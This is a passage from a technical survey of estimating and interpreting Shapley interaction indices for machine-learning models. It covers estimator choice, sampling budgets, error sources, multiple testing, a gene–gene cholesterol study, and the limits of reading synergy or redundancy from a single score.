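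A separate test used CLIP, with 200 pairs of images and captions and budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. No exact values exist for games of this kind, so Thies and colleagues added and removed features in the order given by the explanation and measured how much the model's output changed. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better results for its computing time than ProxySPEX and the linear regression originally used for this task. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower and did not improve the result. The test is weak evidence about the accuracy of individual SII scores, because it targeted the fitted version of the Banzhaf index and mainly measured whether an explanation ranks features correctly.

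### Does the benchmark favour tree proxies?

Thies and colleagues acknowledge that a tree proxy could have an advantage in many of these games because the explained model is also a tree ensemble. With marginal removal, the value function v of a tree ensemble is another tree ensemble, whose inputs indicate which features are present. The proxy therefore belongs to the same class of functions as v and could in principle reproduce it exactly.

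Thies and colleagues reply that ProxySHAP still outperformed other methods on models that aren't trees: TabPFN (a neural network for tables), image and language transformers, graph neural networks, CLIP, and synthetic games. This answers the objection for small games, but there is less evidence for larger ones. They used TabPFN only for tables with up to 25 features, and the image and language games in the main benchmark are no larger. Of the 25 datasets with more than 25 features, 24 use a boosted-tree model. The exception uses a graph network for molecules with up to 35 atoms, and there the linear proxy did better than the tree proxy. The other large games are CLIP, which has no exact values to compare with, and two synthetic games with 70 and 90 features, which were designed to have sparse interactions.

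A tree proxy can do poorly even when the explained model is tree-based. In the *PolySHAP* experiments on single Shapley values, an estimator based on XGBoost did poorly on a synthetic dataset with 60 features, although the explained model was a random forest. Fumagalli and colleagues nevertheless say that tree proxies have an inherent advantage in their tabular games.

The published errors are therefore a fair guide for boosted trees explained in log-odds, but those models rarely need a proxy because their interactions can usually be computed exactly. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, ProxySHAP is the most promising starting point, since regression needs too many evaluations and raw sampling is too noisy. However, the size of ProxySHAP's errors on such a network is mostly unknown.

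### Choosing an estimator

The table covers pair scores only. "Vanishing" bias means that the estimate converges to the exact index as the budget grows.

| Estimator | Number of features | Evaluations of v | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second differences from random orders | Any, if main effects dominate or few pairs matter | About n² for one sample of every pair | None |
| SHAP-IQ | Any, if second differences vary about as much as v itself | Many times n | None |
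| SVARM-IQ | Tested on real models with up to 16 | Enough to reach every stratum | From strata without samples |
| Regression for FSII | Up to about 100 | Several times 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | Vanishing for FSII; differs from the SII if groups of four or more matter |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Up to about 40 | Several times n(n − 1)/2 | Vanishing |
| SPEX | Up to about 1,000 | About 25,500 for 100 features, 38,000 for 1,000 | Remains if many interactions matter |
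| ProxySPEX | Hundreds | 2 to 8 times n · log2(n) | From the proxy and from dropped coefficients |
| ProxySHAP, uncorrected | 30 or more, tested up to 1,776 | From about 1,000 | From the proxy |
| ProxySHAP, corrected | Fewer than 30, or up to about 90 with a large budget | Far more than n; above 10,000 for medium-sized games | Vanishing, with added variance |

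## Setting a budget and testing whether the estimates are reliable

After choosing an estimator, the analyst has to decide how many evaluations to run and whether the resulting scores are accurate enough to use. Both decisions depend on which kind of error matters, because a pair's score can change for three reasons when the analysis is repeated.

### Three sources of error

| Source of error | Change this between runs | Keep this fixed | What reduces the error |
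|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | The seed that draws the coalitions | Model, background rows | More coalitions |
| Background rows | The rows | Model, coalitions | More rows |
| Model fit | The training seed, or a resample of the training data | Background rows, coalitions | More training data, or averaging several fits |

The standard error from a sampling estimator measures how much the estimate varies because of the sampled coalitions. It includes variation from the choice of background rows only if the estimator draws new rows with each coalition, and it never includes variation from fitting the model.

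Suppose a pair has a score of 0.10, which varies with a standard deviation of 0.005 across coalition seeds, 0.02 across sets of background rows and 0.05 across refitted models. If these errors are independent, the total standard deviation is √(0.005² + 0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.054. Evaluating every coalition would remove the first component, but the total would still round to 0.054.

Which of the three error components matter depends on what the estimate is for. An auditor explaining one deployed model, using a published list of background rows, needs to reduce only the coalition error. A scientist asking whether two genes interact needs all three components to be small, and also needs new data.

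### From a pilot to a budget

For estimators that average independent second differences, a short pilot run is enough to set the budget. If σ is the standard deviation of a pair's second differences and h is the wanted half-width of a 95% interval, the number of samples is

m = (1.96 · σ / h)²

With σ = 0.2 and h = 0.02, this gives 384 samples. Each sample takes four evaluations of v, so one pair needs 1,536. With 50 features, sampling random orders takes about 2,500 evaluations to get one sample for each of the 1,225 pairs, so 384 samples per pair take about 960,000. At 10 milliseconds per evaluation, one pair takes 15 seconds and all pairs take 2.7 hours. At one second per evaluation, all pairs take 11 days. Halving h quadruples the number of samples and the running time, so h should be no smaller than the decision requires.

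The pilot's estimate of σ is uncertain. With 50 roughly normal draws and an estimate of 0.2, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.25, which would require 270 to 600 samples. It makes sense to plan for the upper end, or to recompute the confidence interval for the index during the run and stop when it is narrow enough. If the pilot misses rare nonzero second differences, the budget based on it will be far too small.

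No such formula exists for tree proxies. A practical substitute is to double the budget until the scores change by less than h, but the scores can meet this criterion even if the proxy misses the same effect at every budget.

### Games with little variation between coalitions

Some models give nearly the same output whichever features are present. *TN-SHAP-G* includes an analysis of sampling in such games, stated for single Shapley values. It adds random noise to every evaluation of v and asks how many samples a given relative accuracy requires. The same argument works for pairs, with four noisy values in each second difference instead of two. If τ is the standard deviation of the noise, a relative standard error of ε takes

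m = (σ² + 4τ²) / (ε · SII)²

samples. For an SII of 0.01 with σ = 0.02, a relative error of 10% takes 400 samples without noise and 10,400 with τ = 0.05. If the whole game shrinks by a factor of ten while the noise stays the same, the second figure rises to about a million, and the first doesn't change.

Little variation in the game's values is therefore harmless by itself. Noise causes problems when it doesn't shrink along with that variation, as can happen when each evaluation draws a few new background rows or a language model generates its answer at random. *TN-SHAP-G* also suggests that σ tends to stay large relative to the scores in these games because the features are redundant, but its proof doesn't cover that claim. With a fixed baseline and a deterministic model, τ is zero. Otherwise, sharing background rows within each second difference usually removes much of the noise, and a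 language model's output probabilities are better to use than its sampled text.

### Screening in two stages

Sampling all pairs together would use most of the 960,000 evaluations on pairs that hardly interact. A more efficient plan is to estimate every pair roughly, then sample only the strongest pairs accurately. Sampling pairs separately takes 1,536 evaluations per pair, so this second step takes fewer than 960,000 evaluations if fewer than 625 pairs remain.

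For example, 600 random orders require 60,000 evaluations and give each of the 1,225 pairs 24 samples on average, for a standard error of 0.2/√24 = 0.041. Sampling the 50 pairs with the largest scores in magnitude 384 times each takes another 76,800 evaluations. The total is 136,800, about a seventh of the full budget.

Keeping only the 50 highest-scoring pairs can drop real interactions. If nearly all pairs have an index close to zero, the 50th largest score will be around 0.084 from noise alone. A pair with a true index of 0.15 scores above that 95% of the time, but a pair with an index of 0.10 does so only two times in three. Keeping 100 pairs instead of 50 raises the chance of retaining a pair with an index of 0.10 to about 76% and requires another 76,800 evaluations.

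The final scores should come from the second stage alone. A pair with no interaction passes the first stage only because sampling error made its estimate large, and averaging the two stages would keep part of that error.

Many analysts instead screen features by their individual scores, which reduces the number of evaluations but can drop the strongest interaction in the model. Keeping ten features leaves 45 pairs, which need only 69,120 evaluations. But if v is 1 only when exactly one of two features is present, each feature adds 1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second. Both Shapley values are then 0, so the screen would drop the pair even though its interaction is −2. Tree proxies also fail in this case.

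Screening by each feature's effect alone is even riskier. In the earlier model f = x1 · x2, with independent inputs of −1 or 1, knowing only one feature of the row (1, 1) leaves the expected output at 0, so both effects are zero. The Shapley values are both 1/2, so screening by them would keep the pair. A rough first pass over pairs takes more computation than either shortcut, but it can find interactions that don't show up in single-feature scores.

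### Testing 1,225 pairs at once

An interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of an interaction when many pairs are tested. With 50 features, a 5% test would flag about 61 of the 1,225 pairs by chance if none of them interacted. If ten pairs did interact and the test found all ten, roughly 86% of the flagged pairs would be false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,225 pairs, an estimate then has to be 4.1 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Keeping a half-width of 0.02 at that level takes about 1,680 samples per pair, or 4.2 million evaluations. If screening leaves 50 pairs and the second stage uses new samples, the correction has to count only those 50. The threshold then falls to 3.29 standard errors, and the second stage takes about 217,000 evaluations.

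Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. To keep this rate at 10%, we sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.1 · k/1,225, and report the first k pairs. If ten pairs are reported, the threshold is about 0.0008, twenty times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00004.

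These tests check whether a pair's index in a fixed model is exactly zero. In a neural network it almost never is, so with a large enough budget nearly every pair will test as significant. The size of the index and its interval are more useful than the p-value, and the smallest size that would matter, chosen in advance, is a better threshold than zero.

### Four checks, in order

Repeating the estimate with different seeds tests whether the reported standard errors are reliable. For an unbiased estimator, this needs no extra budget, because the existing budget can be split into, say, five independent runs and the results averaged. For each pair, the test compares the standard deviation across runs with the standard error reported for one run. Five runs give little information about any one pair, but pooling the comparison over all 1,225 pairs shows clearly whether the reported errors are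 too small. A proxy should get the full budget in each run, because its bias depends on the sample size.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested their error formula for KernelSHAP on a game with four features, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The spread of the estimates fell in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size and matched the formula well, even at 256. This is an easy case because the game has only 14 coalitions to sample, so 256 draws include each one about 18 times on average. With 50 features, most coalitions would never be sampled.

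Comparing runs with different random seeds reveals random error but not bias. For example, code that chooses each coalition by flipping a fair coin for every other feature will produce similar estimates across seeds as the sample grows, but they will converge to the Banzhaf interaction index instead of the Shapley interaction index.

Readers usually look at the top of the list, so one test of reliability is how many of the ten strongest pairs two runs share. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and two random lists of ten would share 0.08 pairs on average. An overlap of three is therefore far better than chance, but still not good enough to report a top ten. Low overlap often comes from near-ties. If the tenth and eleventh scores are truly 0.050 and 0.045, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01, a new run reverses them 36% of the time. It is better to report such pairs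 as a group than to run enough evaluations to order them.

A fitted proxy should also predict v on held-out coalitions, which were not used to fit it. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in v that the proxy explains. In *TN-SHAP-G*, held-out R² and the accuracy of the scores rose together during training, which supports using R² to decide when to stop training. However, a high R² is a poor guarantee that the scores for pairs are accurate. The following results are for molecules with up to 20 atoms, for which the exact scores were computed by enumeration. Similarity means cosine similarity, and the baseline is the value that replaces an absent atom's features.

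| Baseline | Held-out R² | Similarity, single features | Similarity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| Zeros | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.878 |
| Ones | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |

The proxy has its highest R² with the baseline of ones, even though its pair scores are least accurate there. R² measures the proxy's error relative to the total variation in v, and v varies about 30 times as much with the baseline of ones as with the mean baseline. Leaving 0.9% of that variance unexplained therefore means a typical error of about 0.6, compared with 0.04 for the mean baseline. If most of the variation comes from single features, a proxy can reach a high R² while getting the interactions wrong.

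We can avoid this by testing the second differences themselves. For each of 500 random pairs, we draw a coalition from the distribution that defines the SII, compute the second difference from the four values of v, and compare it with the proxy's second difference. This takes 2,000 evaluations of v and measures the proxy's error in the quantity that the SII averages.

One test is to run the same code, with the same budget, on a synthetic game that has as many features as the model and chosen Möbius coefficients. The true SII can be computed from these coefficients without enumeration. The game should have main effects as large as the model's, a few pairs without main effects, and some larger groups. A group of four is enough to expose the coin-flip error. Comparing the estimates with the true values also immediately reveals wrong factors of two.

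A harder test for tree proxies is to add the synthetic game to the model's own values. The SII is linear, so each pair's score should change by exactly its known synthetic index. An analyst who has stored the sampled coalitions can refit the trees without calling the model again.

### Why a correct total proves little

Checking that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅) is popular because it takes only two evaluations, but many estimators pass regardless of other errors. KernelSHAP, as Mayer and Wüthrich write it, solves for all but one of the Shapley values and sets the last so that the total is correct. Regression for FSII imposes the same condition. With 50 features, the check is one equation for 1,275 single and pair terms, so an error of +5 in one pair and −5 in another leaves the total unchanged.

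The test is weak even for estimators that don't impose the total. *TN-SHAP-G* reports totals that were off by 0.0000001 to 0.00001 for proteins with up to 620 nodes, while held-out R² was above 0.8. By the efficiency axiom, exact scores computed from a surrogate pass the test if the surrogate matches the model on the full and empty coalitions, even though it could leave up to a fifth of the variance on other coalitions unexplained. A wrong total does reveal a mistake, so the check is worth running, but it can't replace the other four.

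### Spurious effects from too few background rows

Evaluating more coalitions can't correct a noisy value function. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with a synthetic game in which they evaluated every coalition. Ten features are uniform between 0 and 1, and k of them define a checkerboard in k dimensions. A function returns 0 on one colour and 1 on the other. If each colour covers half the space, knowing fewer than k of these features reveals nothing about the colour. Then v(S) is 1/2 unless S contains all k features, and the only interaction has order k, with a coefficient of 1/2 or −1/2.

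They estimated each v(S) from between 100 and 1,000,000 rows and repeated this with five random datasets. With too few rows, the decomposition contained lower-order effects that the function doesn't have. For k = 3, these effects disappeared as the number of rows grew. For k = 7, the large interaction was reliably visible, but precise estimates would have required impractically many rows.

The difference arises because a larger group's coefficient combines more noisy averages. An average of r zeros and ones has a standard error of about 0.5/√r. The Möbius coefficient of a pair of the k features combines four such averages, so its standard error is 1/√r, or 0.1 with 100 rows. The coefficient of a group of seven combines 128 values, and only the full coalition's value is exact. Its standard error is 5.6/√r, or 0.56 with 100 rows, which is larger than the true effect.

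Bordt and von Luxburg found the same problem in a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on travel data. With 500 rows per evaluation, their plot showed interactions of order four and five, some of which vanished at 5,000 rows. Using all 133,549 training rows made almost no further difference to the plot. Many small higher-order coefficients were still imprecise with 5,000 rows, though, while main effects were already accurate with 500.

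New coalition seeds would not have revealed any of this, because no coalitions were sampled. Someone who enumerates every coalition of a 15-feature model and reports "exact" interactions can easily make this mistake. The remedy is to redraw the background rows and repeat the analysis with several times as many.

### Genes and cholesterol

When the question is about the world and not just the fitted model, variation between model fits matters as well. *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* describes a search for pairs of genes that jointly affect cholesterol, using records of 424,389 people in the UK Biobank. The researchers chose 65 genes with known large effects on blood chemistry. These genes contained 17,168 usable SNPs, which are positions where people's DNA commonly differs. The researchers pruned these to about 4,000 for each outcome (HDL, LDL and total cholesterol).

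The network compresses each gene's SNPs separately into a single number. Later layers combine the 65 numbers into a prediction, so any interaction between genes must arise in those layers. The score for two genes is the average second difference between their numbers, with removed genes set to their means. The equal-probability sampling makes this a Banzhaf interaction rather than the SII. The researchers took absolute values for each person in the test set and averaged over people, then over 50 networks trained from different starting points. Averaging over networks reduces the variation between fits.

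A score built from absolute values is positive even when its parts are pure noise, so comparing it with zero would be useless. The researchers built a reference distribution by permutation:

1. Train a second network in which the gene numbers only add up, so that it can learn main effects but no interactions between genes.
2. Subtract its predictions from the real outcomes and shuffle these residuals among people.
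3. Add the shuffled residuals back to the predictions. The new outcomes keep the main effects but contain no interaction.
4. Train the interaction network on the new outcomes, compute all scores, and repeat with other shuffles.

Older tests remove the main effects by shuffling the outcome itself or training on shuffled residuals alone. In simulations, networks trained on such data learned quite different gene numbers and produced reference scores that were far too low, so most pairs looked significant whether they interacted or not. The new procedure keeps the main effects, and its p-values were close to uniform on data without interactions, as they should be. It retrains the network for every shuffle, so the reference distribution also includes interactions that a network learns by chance, which a standard error from coalition sampling leaves out.

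Testing all 2,080 pairs of 65 genes for three outcomes takes 6,240 tests, and a 5% threshold would flag about 312 of them by chance. The researchers controlled the false discovery rate at 10% and found 19 candidates: six for HDL, seven for LDL and six for total cholesterol. About two of the 19 should be false positives.

They then tested the interactions on FINRISK, a Finnish dataset of 4,620 people. It was too small to train a network, so they checked whether each interaction learned from British data predicted what remained of the Finnish outcomes after subtracting the two genes' linear effects. Nine of the 19 interactions passed at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. These nine cover eight distinct gene pairs, because LDLR and APOE appear for both LDL and total cholesterol. Those two outcomes overlap heavily, so the repeated pair is not independent evidence.

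The effects were small. Adding a replicated interaction raised R² by 1.3% on average (range 0.2% to 3.9%). A simpler regression, which represents each gene by its most strongly associated SNP and multiplies the two, gave p-values below 0.05 for only six of the 19 candidates. Even so, it generally had more power than the network on the UK Biobank data, and the researchers recommend the network as a supplement. Choosing genes by their main effects can miss interactions among the genes left out, as the researchers acknowledge, but it doesn't invalidate the test for the genes they kept.

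Sampling enough coalitions can establish an interaction in one fitted model to any accuracy. For instance, it can show that LIPC and LIPG raise predicted HDL beyond their separate effects only when both gene numbers are high, but not whether the genes do this in people. The permutation test partly addresses that question by checking whether training would produce such a score from data without interactions. Replication in other people is stronger evidence, but the interaction pattern tested here is the difference between two separately trained networks, so it may contain some curvature in a single gene's effect. Subtracting linear effects from the Finnish outcomes would not remove that curvature. The researchers also transformed cholesterol to a normal distribution before training, and such a transformation can create or remove an interaction.

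### iLOCO: intervals from refitted models

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, put confidence intervals on interactions by refitting the model. Write Δ(j) for the increase in prediction error when the model is trained without feature j, and Δ(j, k) for the increase without both. Their score is

iLOCO(j, k) = Δ(j) + Δ(k) − Δ(j, k)

If v(S) is minus the error of a model trained on the features in S, the iLOCO score equals v(N) − v(N \ {j}) − v(N \ {k}) + v(N \ {j, k}), the second difference with every other feature present. The SII of the same game would average this with the second differences at all smaller coalitions, each of which needs its own trained models. iLOCO requires four models for one pair and 1,276 for all pairs of 50 features.

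In the simpler version, half the data is used to train the models, and each row in the other half gives one value of the score. The average of these values and its standard error give a confidence interval that requires only independent rows and a mild condition on extreme values. The interval accounts for the random choice of test rows, but it applies only to the models trained on the first half. Another split would produce different models and so change the quantity being estimated.

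The faster version trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of rows and features. To leave out a feature, it averages the small models trained without that feature, so it needs no further training. It only works for ensembles of this kind. In simulations with a pair that had no interaction, the 90% intervals from both versions contained the target about 90% of the time, or slightly more often, when there was enough data. With 50 repetitions, the observed coverage has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the simulations could not detect a small shortfall.

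Little and colleagues also compare iLOCO with FSII, which they call Faith-Shap. In one simulation, the only interaction is a product of three features. FSII ranked the pair of features 1 and 2 first about a quarter of the time, which they suggest is a sign of poor calibration. But FSII gives each pair half of a triple's effect by design, so each of the triple's three pairs should rank first about a third of the time. The fast version of iLOCO almost never ranked the pair first, probably because each small model used only two of the ten features and could not learn a three-way product. For squared error and independent features, the exact iLOCO score would include the triple's full contribution.

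Faith-Shap took 70 seconds with 10 features and 20 hours with 20, while the fast version took 24 and 27 seconds on 11 parallel processes. The Faith-Shap time grew by a factor of 1,037, close to the 2^10 growth in the number of coalitions. These runs evidently enumerated all coalitions, and a sampled estimate would have taken far less time.

Little and colleagues plot 90% intervals for 40 pairs of ingredients in an analysis of 15,972 cocktail recipes. They aim to control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their target. Ordinary 90% intervals control this rate if the analyst reports every pair or chooses pairs without looking at the scores. With 200 ingredients there are 19,900 pairs. To control the rate when reporting only the 40 strongest, the analyst would have to use a level of 1 − 0.1 · 40/19,900, or 99.98%, which makes the intervals 2.3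 times as wide.

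## What the numbers do and do not say about the model

Even an exact interaction score needs interpreting. *TN-SHAP-G* gives the usual reading, that a positive index indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy. This reading is right for some predictions and wrong for others, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### What the sign depends on

Two small models are enough to test the usual interpretation of the interaction index. AND outputs 1 when both of its binary features are 1, and OR outputs 1 when at least one of them is. All four combinations of values are equally common in the background data. Removal is marginal, which means that the model's output is averaged over the background values of the removed features.

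| Model and row | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND at (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/4 |
| AND at (0, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/4 |
| AND at (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| OR at (1, 1) | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |

With only two features, all five indices give these same scores.

The usual reading fits AND at (1, 1), which needs both features, and OR at (1, 1), where either feature is enough. Oh compares the OR case with AND at (1, 0), which has the same score of −1/4 for a different reason. Feature 1 alone makes an output of 1 more likely, but feature 2 is 0 and keeps the output at 0, so it blocks feature 1 rather than substituting for it. The usual reading also fails for AND at (0, 0). The score is positive, but the features are redundant because either zero is enough to make the output 0.

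The sign depends on where the row lies relative to the background data. For a product term c · xi · xj and independent background values, the interaction is

c · (xi − μi) · (xj − μj)

where μi and μj are the background means. AND is the case c = 1. OR equals x1 + x2 − x1 · x2, so it has c = −1. The score has the same sign as c only if both features lie on the same side of their means.

In Oh's insurance model, smoking alone raises a smoker's predicted cost by about $18,800. The rest of the person's record adds an average of $7,198 to that effect for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30, and subtracts an average of $8,804 for smokers below 30. Smoking still raises the predicted cost for the second group by about $10,000. The negative number means that this increase is smaller than smoking's average effect across the background data, not that smoking duplicates information in the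 rest of the record.

Comparing the interaction with the effect of each feature alone, v({i}) − v(∅) and v({j}) − v(∅), resolves most of the ambiguity. If the two effects have the same sign, an interaction with that sign means the features reinforce each other, and an interaction with the opposite sign means they overlap. This rule classifies three of the four cases correctly. The exception is AND at (1, 0), where the single effects are +1/4 and −1/4, so neither description fits.

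Dhamdhere and colleagues interpreted a random forest for Boston house prices in this way. When the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative but the interactions were mostly positive, and they called such features substitutes. Their terms aren't consistent, though, because in their sentiment classifier they call an interaction whose sign is also opposite to that of the main effects "complementarity". It is safer to report all three numbers than a label alone.

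### Six labels for how a feature acts

Oh's own method gives each feature in a prediction one of six labels. It compares three quantities, averaged over background rows:

- A, the feature's effect alone, with all other features removed
- B, its effect in context, with all other features present
- C, the effect of all the other features together, with this one removed

The method applies the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

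1. Inactive: A and B are both too small to matter.
2. Standalone: A and B are about equal.
3. Reversed: A and B have opposite signs.
4. Amplified: B is larger than A in magnitude.
5. Redundant: B is smaller than A, but C has the same sign as A and makes up at least half of the lost effect.
6. Gated: B is smaller than A, and the other features don't make up for the loss.

Feature 1 has A = 1/4 and B = 0 both in OR at (1, 1) and in AND at (1, 0). Because C is 1/4 in OR and −1/4 in AND, feature 1 is labeled redundant in OR and gated in AND. Feature 2 in AND at (1, 0) has A = −1/4 and B = −1/2, so it is labeled amplified. No symmetric pair score can express this difference between the two features in AND.

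Oh tested whether pair scores can find the pairs that interact and, separately, whether they can identify how those pairs interact. For the first test, Oh trained a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on functions of eight features with known interactions. If a function had m interacting pairs, Oh measured the share of the m highest-scoring pairs that truly interacted. When applied to the true function itself, k-SII found every interacting pair. On the fitted models it scored 0.94 to 0.95, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for Oh's own pair score. Oh computed k-SII from all 256 coalitions, so none of its errors came from sampling coalitions. Where a formula gave the true interaction, k-SII had the right sign in 97% to 98% of cases.

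Pair scores did much worse at identifying mechanisms. Oh first tried to derive the labels from a feature's own k-SII term and its pair score. This method's accuracy was at least 0.99 for amplified, reversed and standalone features, 0 for redundant and gated ones, and about 0.50 overall. The zeros make the method look worse than it was, because half of the test cases were redundant or gated, and a coin flip between those two labels would have raised the overall accuracy to about 0.75.

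The scores of the other features contain the missing information. Oh applied the six rules to k-SII values, using the feature's own term for A, that term plus all the feature's pair scores for B, and the total attribution of the other features for C. This version had an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.86, or 0.88 to 0.91 when the fifth rule checked only the sign of C. Oh's own estimator scored 0.86 to 0.88. An analyst who already has k-SII values can therefore produce labels of about the same accuracy without running the model again.

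Results on four real datasets support the same conclusion. Oh trained a classifier to predict whether a feature would be redundant or gated. It was right 66% of the time when given the feature's SHAP value, main effect and total interaction. Adding the attribution of the other features raised its accuracy to 96.5%. These figures measure agreement with Oh's labels, since nobody knows the true mechanism in real data.

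The labels also depend on the threshold below which the user treats an effect as irrelevant. At a threshold of 1% of the output's standard deviation, 60% to 70% of the labels on fitted models matched those on the true function, compared with 97% at a threshold of 20%. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand predictions.

### When positive and negative interactions cancel

Two features can interact strongly and still have an SII of zero. In the majority vote among three features, any pair has a second difference of 1 without the third feature and −1 with it. These average to an SII of 0, the same as for two features that never interact. A medical condition that turns a helpful drug combination into a harmful one could produce the same pattern.

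Adding voters doesn't remove the cancellation. Suppose that v depends only on the size of the coalition, and write v(s) for the value of any coalition with s members. The SII gives every size equal weight, so the terms in the middle cancel:

SII(i, j) = ((v(n) − v(n − 1)) − (v(1) − v(0))) / (n − 1)

When a model's output depends only on how many features are present, the Shapley interaction index for a pair depends only on the contributions of the first and last features to join. In a majority vote among 21 features, neither of these changes the result, so every pair has an index of 0 even though the eleventh feature to join does change it.

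The spread of the second differences reveals the cancellation. In the vote among three features, their standard deviation is 1, compared with 0 for a pair that never interacts. Analysts who sample second differences get the standard deviation along with the average. Sample reuse doesn't provide it, but a few hundred second differences for each important pair are enough to estimate it.

Sorting these draws by whether a third feature was in the coalition can then show which feature switches the interaction. Each candidate feature is in the coalition in half of the draws on average. With 384 draws and a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the means of the two halves has a standard error of about 0.02. A model with 50 features has 48 candidates per pair, so the threshold for a finding has to account for multiple tests.

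### The three-way XOR theorem

A pair can also have a nonzero score when its two features have a joint effect only in combination with a third. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for the XOR of three binary features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With uniform background data, v(S) is 1/2 unless S contains every feature, as in the checkerboard game. The triple is therefore the only nonempty set with a nonzero Möbius coefficient, which equals the output minus 1/2.

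For any pair, the second difference is 0 without the third feature. With it, the second difference is 1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when the output is 0, so the SII is 1/4 or −1/4. The usual reading is that all three pairs are synergistic when the output is 1 and redundant when it is 0, but the function is the same in both cases and has no purely pairwise effect.

The theorem also states that STII and FSII give zero for every pair. The proof relies on the claim that these indices keep each effect at the order where it occurs, which is true if their maximum order is at least three. At maximum order two, STII assigns one third of the triple's effect to each pair, and FSII assigns one half.

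| Index | Pair, maximum order two | Pair, maximum order three | Triple, maximum order three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | ±1/4 | ±1/4 | ±1/2 |
| k-SII | ±1/4 | 0 | ±1/2 |
| STII | ±1/6 | 0 | ±1/2 |
| FSII | ±1/4 | 0 | ±1/2 |

Aghilar and colleagues divide the indices into those that erase a higher-order effect and those that spread it over the pairs. The indices k-SII, STII and FSII do one or the other depending on the maximum order.

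They also say that the theorem shows an exact failure for this function, not a universal impossibility, though they expect the same problem in models whose effects all involve three or more features. The result also depends on the background data. With a fixed baseline of zeros, XOR at (1, 1, 1) has a coefficient of −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. The SII for each pair is then −2 + 4/2 = 0, so the same function becomes an example of cancellation.

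### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing the single score with three numbers per feature. They measure the model's expected loss when only the features in a coalition are known, and define a feature's gain as how much adding it to the coalition lowers that loss. The unique part is the smallest gain over all coalitions. The redundant part is the gain from adding the feature to the empty coalition, minus the smallest gain. The synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain from adding the feature to the empty coalition. The three parts add up to the largest gain. In the XOR model, a feature's gain is 1/2 if both other features are present and 0 otherwise, so its unique, redundant and synergistic parts are 0, 0 and 1/2.

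One alternative measures synergy and redundancy separately for each pair. With v equal to minus the loss, synergy is the largest positive second difference over all coalitions, and redundancy is the magnitude of the most negative one. If a pair has second differences of 1 and −1 that average to 0, its SII is 0, but its synergy and redundancy are both 1.

The next table shows the decomposition for feature 1 in the AND and OR examples, with squared error as the loss and the model's own output as the correct answer.

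| Model and row | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND at (1, 1) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| AND at (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| AND at (1, 0) | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| OR at (1, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

This separates the two cases that had the same score of −1/4. It also treats AND at (0, 0) as redundancy, because lowering the loss counts as a gain whether the output is 0 or 1. For AND at (1, 0), feature 1 gets a synergistic part of 1/4 even though it never lowers the loss in any coalition. Knowing only that feature 1 is 1 makes a wrong output more likely. The word "synergistic" can mislead readers as easily as a plus sign can, because the 1/4 measures how completely feature 2 undoes that damage.

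These parts are also harder to estimate than averages. In a model with 50 features, each pair has 2^48 coalitions of other features, and a sample may miss the one with the most extreme value. Aghilar and colleagues tested their sampling method on synthetic data with eight features and known roles. The estimates correlated with the true roles at 0.98 for unique parts and 0.91 for pairwise synergy. For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs.

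Their main comparison with the existing indices is hard to interpret. It divides the sum of a pair's parts by the pair's score. The ratio for the SII was 411 on networks trained to compute the three-way XOR, whereas the theorem's values would give (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. A ratio of 411 requires pair scores of around 0.001, which could result from averaging scores of 1/4 and −1/4 over many rows before dividing. The ratio is weak evidence of what the score misses in a single prediction.

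The study of ten attention heads in GPT-2 is more informative because it covers every coalition. Among three heads that copy names to the output, the average pair had a synergy of 0.27 and a redundancy of 0.17. A single signed score would have combined them. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but synergy is larger for these three heads. In a later analysis of 26 heads, their redundancy was slightly larger than their synergy, at 0.24 and 0.20.

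### What a single score is still good for

Scalar indices can be defended as averages with exact definitions. In the XOR model, the SII of 1/4 is the average of 0 and 1/2, and it correctly gives the change in one feature's Shapley value when another is present. However, it is a mistake to read an average as a description of how the model combines the features.

Raising the maximum order recovers much of what averaging loses. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that k-SII, STII and FSII recover a model's separate terms if the maximum order is at least the size of the largest group of features with a joint effect. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) shows that this condition is also necessary for FSII under conditional removal. A four-way XOR would therefore cause the same problem at maximum order three. The list of values also becomes too long to read, since 50 features form 19,600 triples.

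Enouen and Liu suggest that single-feature scores are generally trustworthy if an additive model predicts as accurately as the original model or can easily reproduce its predictions. For pair scores, the additive model should also include pair terms. Reproducing the predictions is the better test, because equal accuracy shows only that the task doesn't need larger groups of features, and the original model may still use them.

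Inspecting second differences by context takes less work than computing all triples. In the XOR model, every sampled difference is 0 when the context excludes the third feature and has magnitude 1/2 when the context includes it. This pattern identifies the triple.

### Wordings that a result supports

The wordings in this table apply only when sampling error is too small to explain the result. Values for removed features are drawn from their marginal distribution, except where noted in the table.

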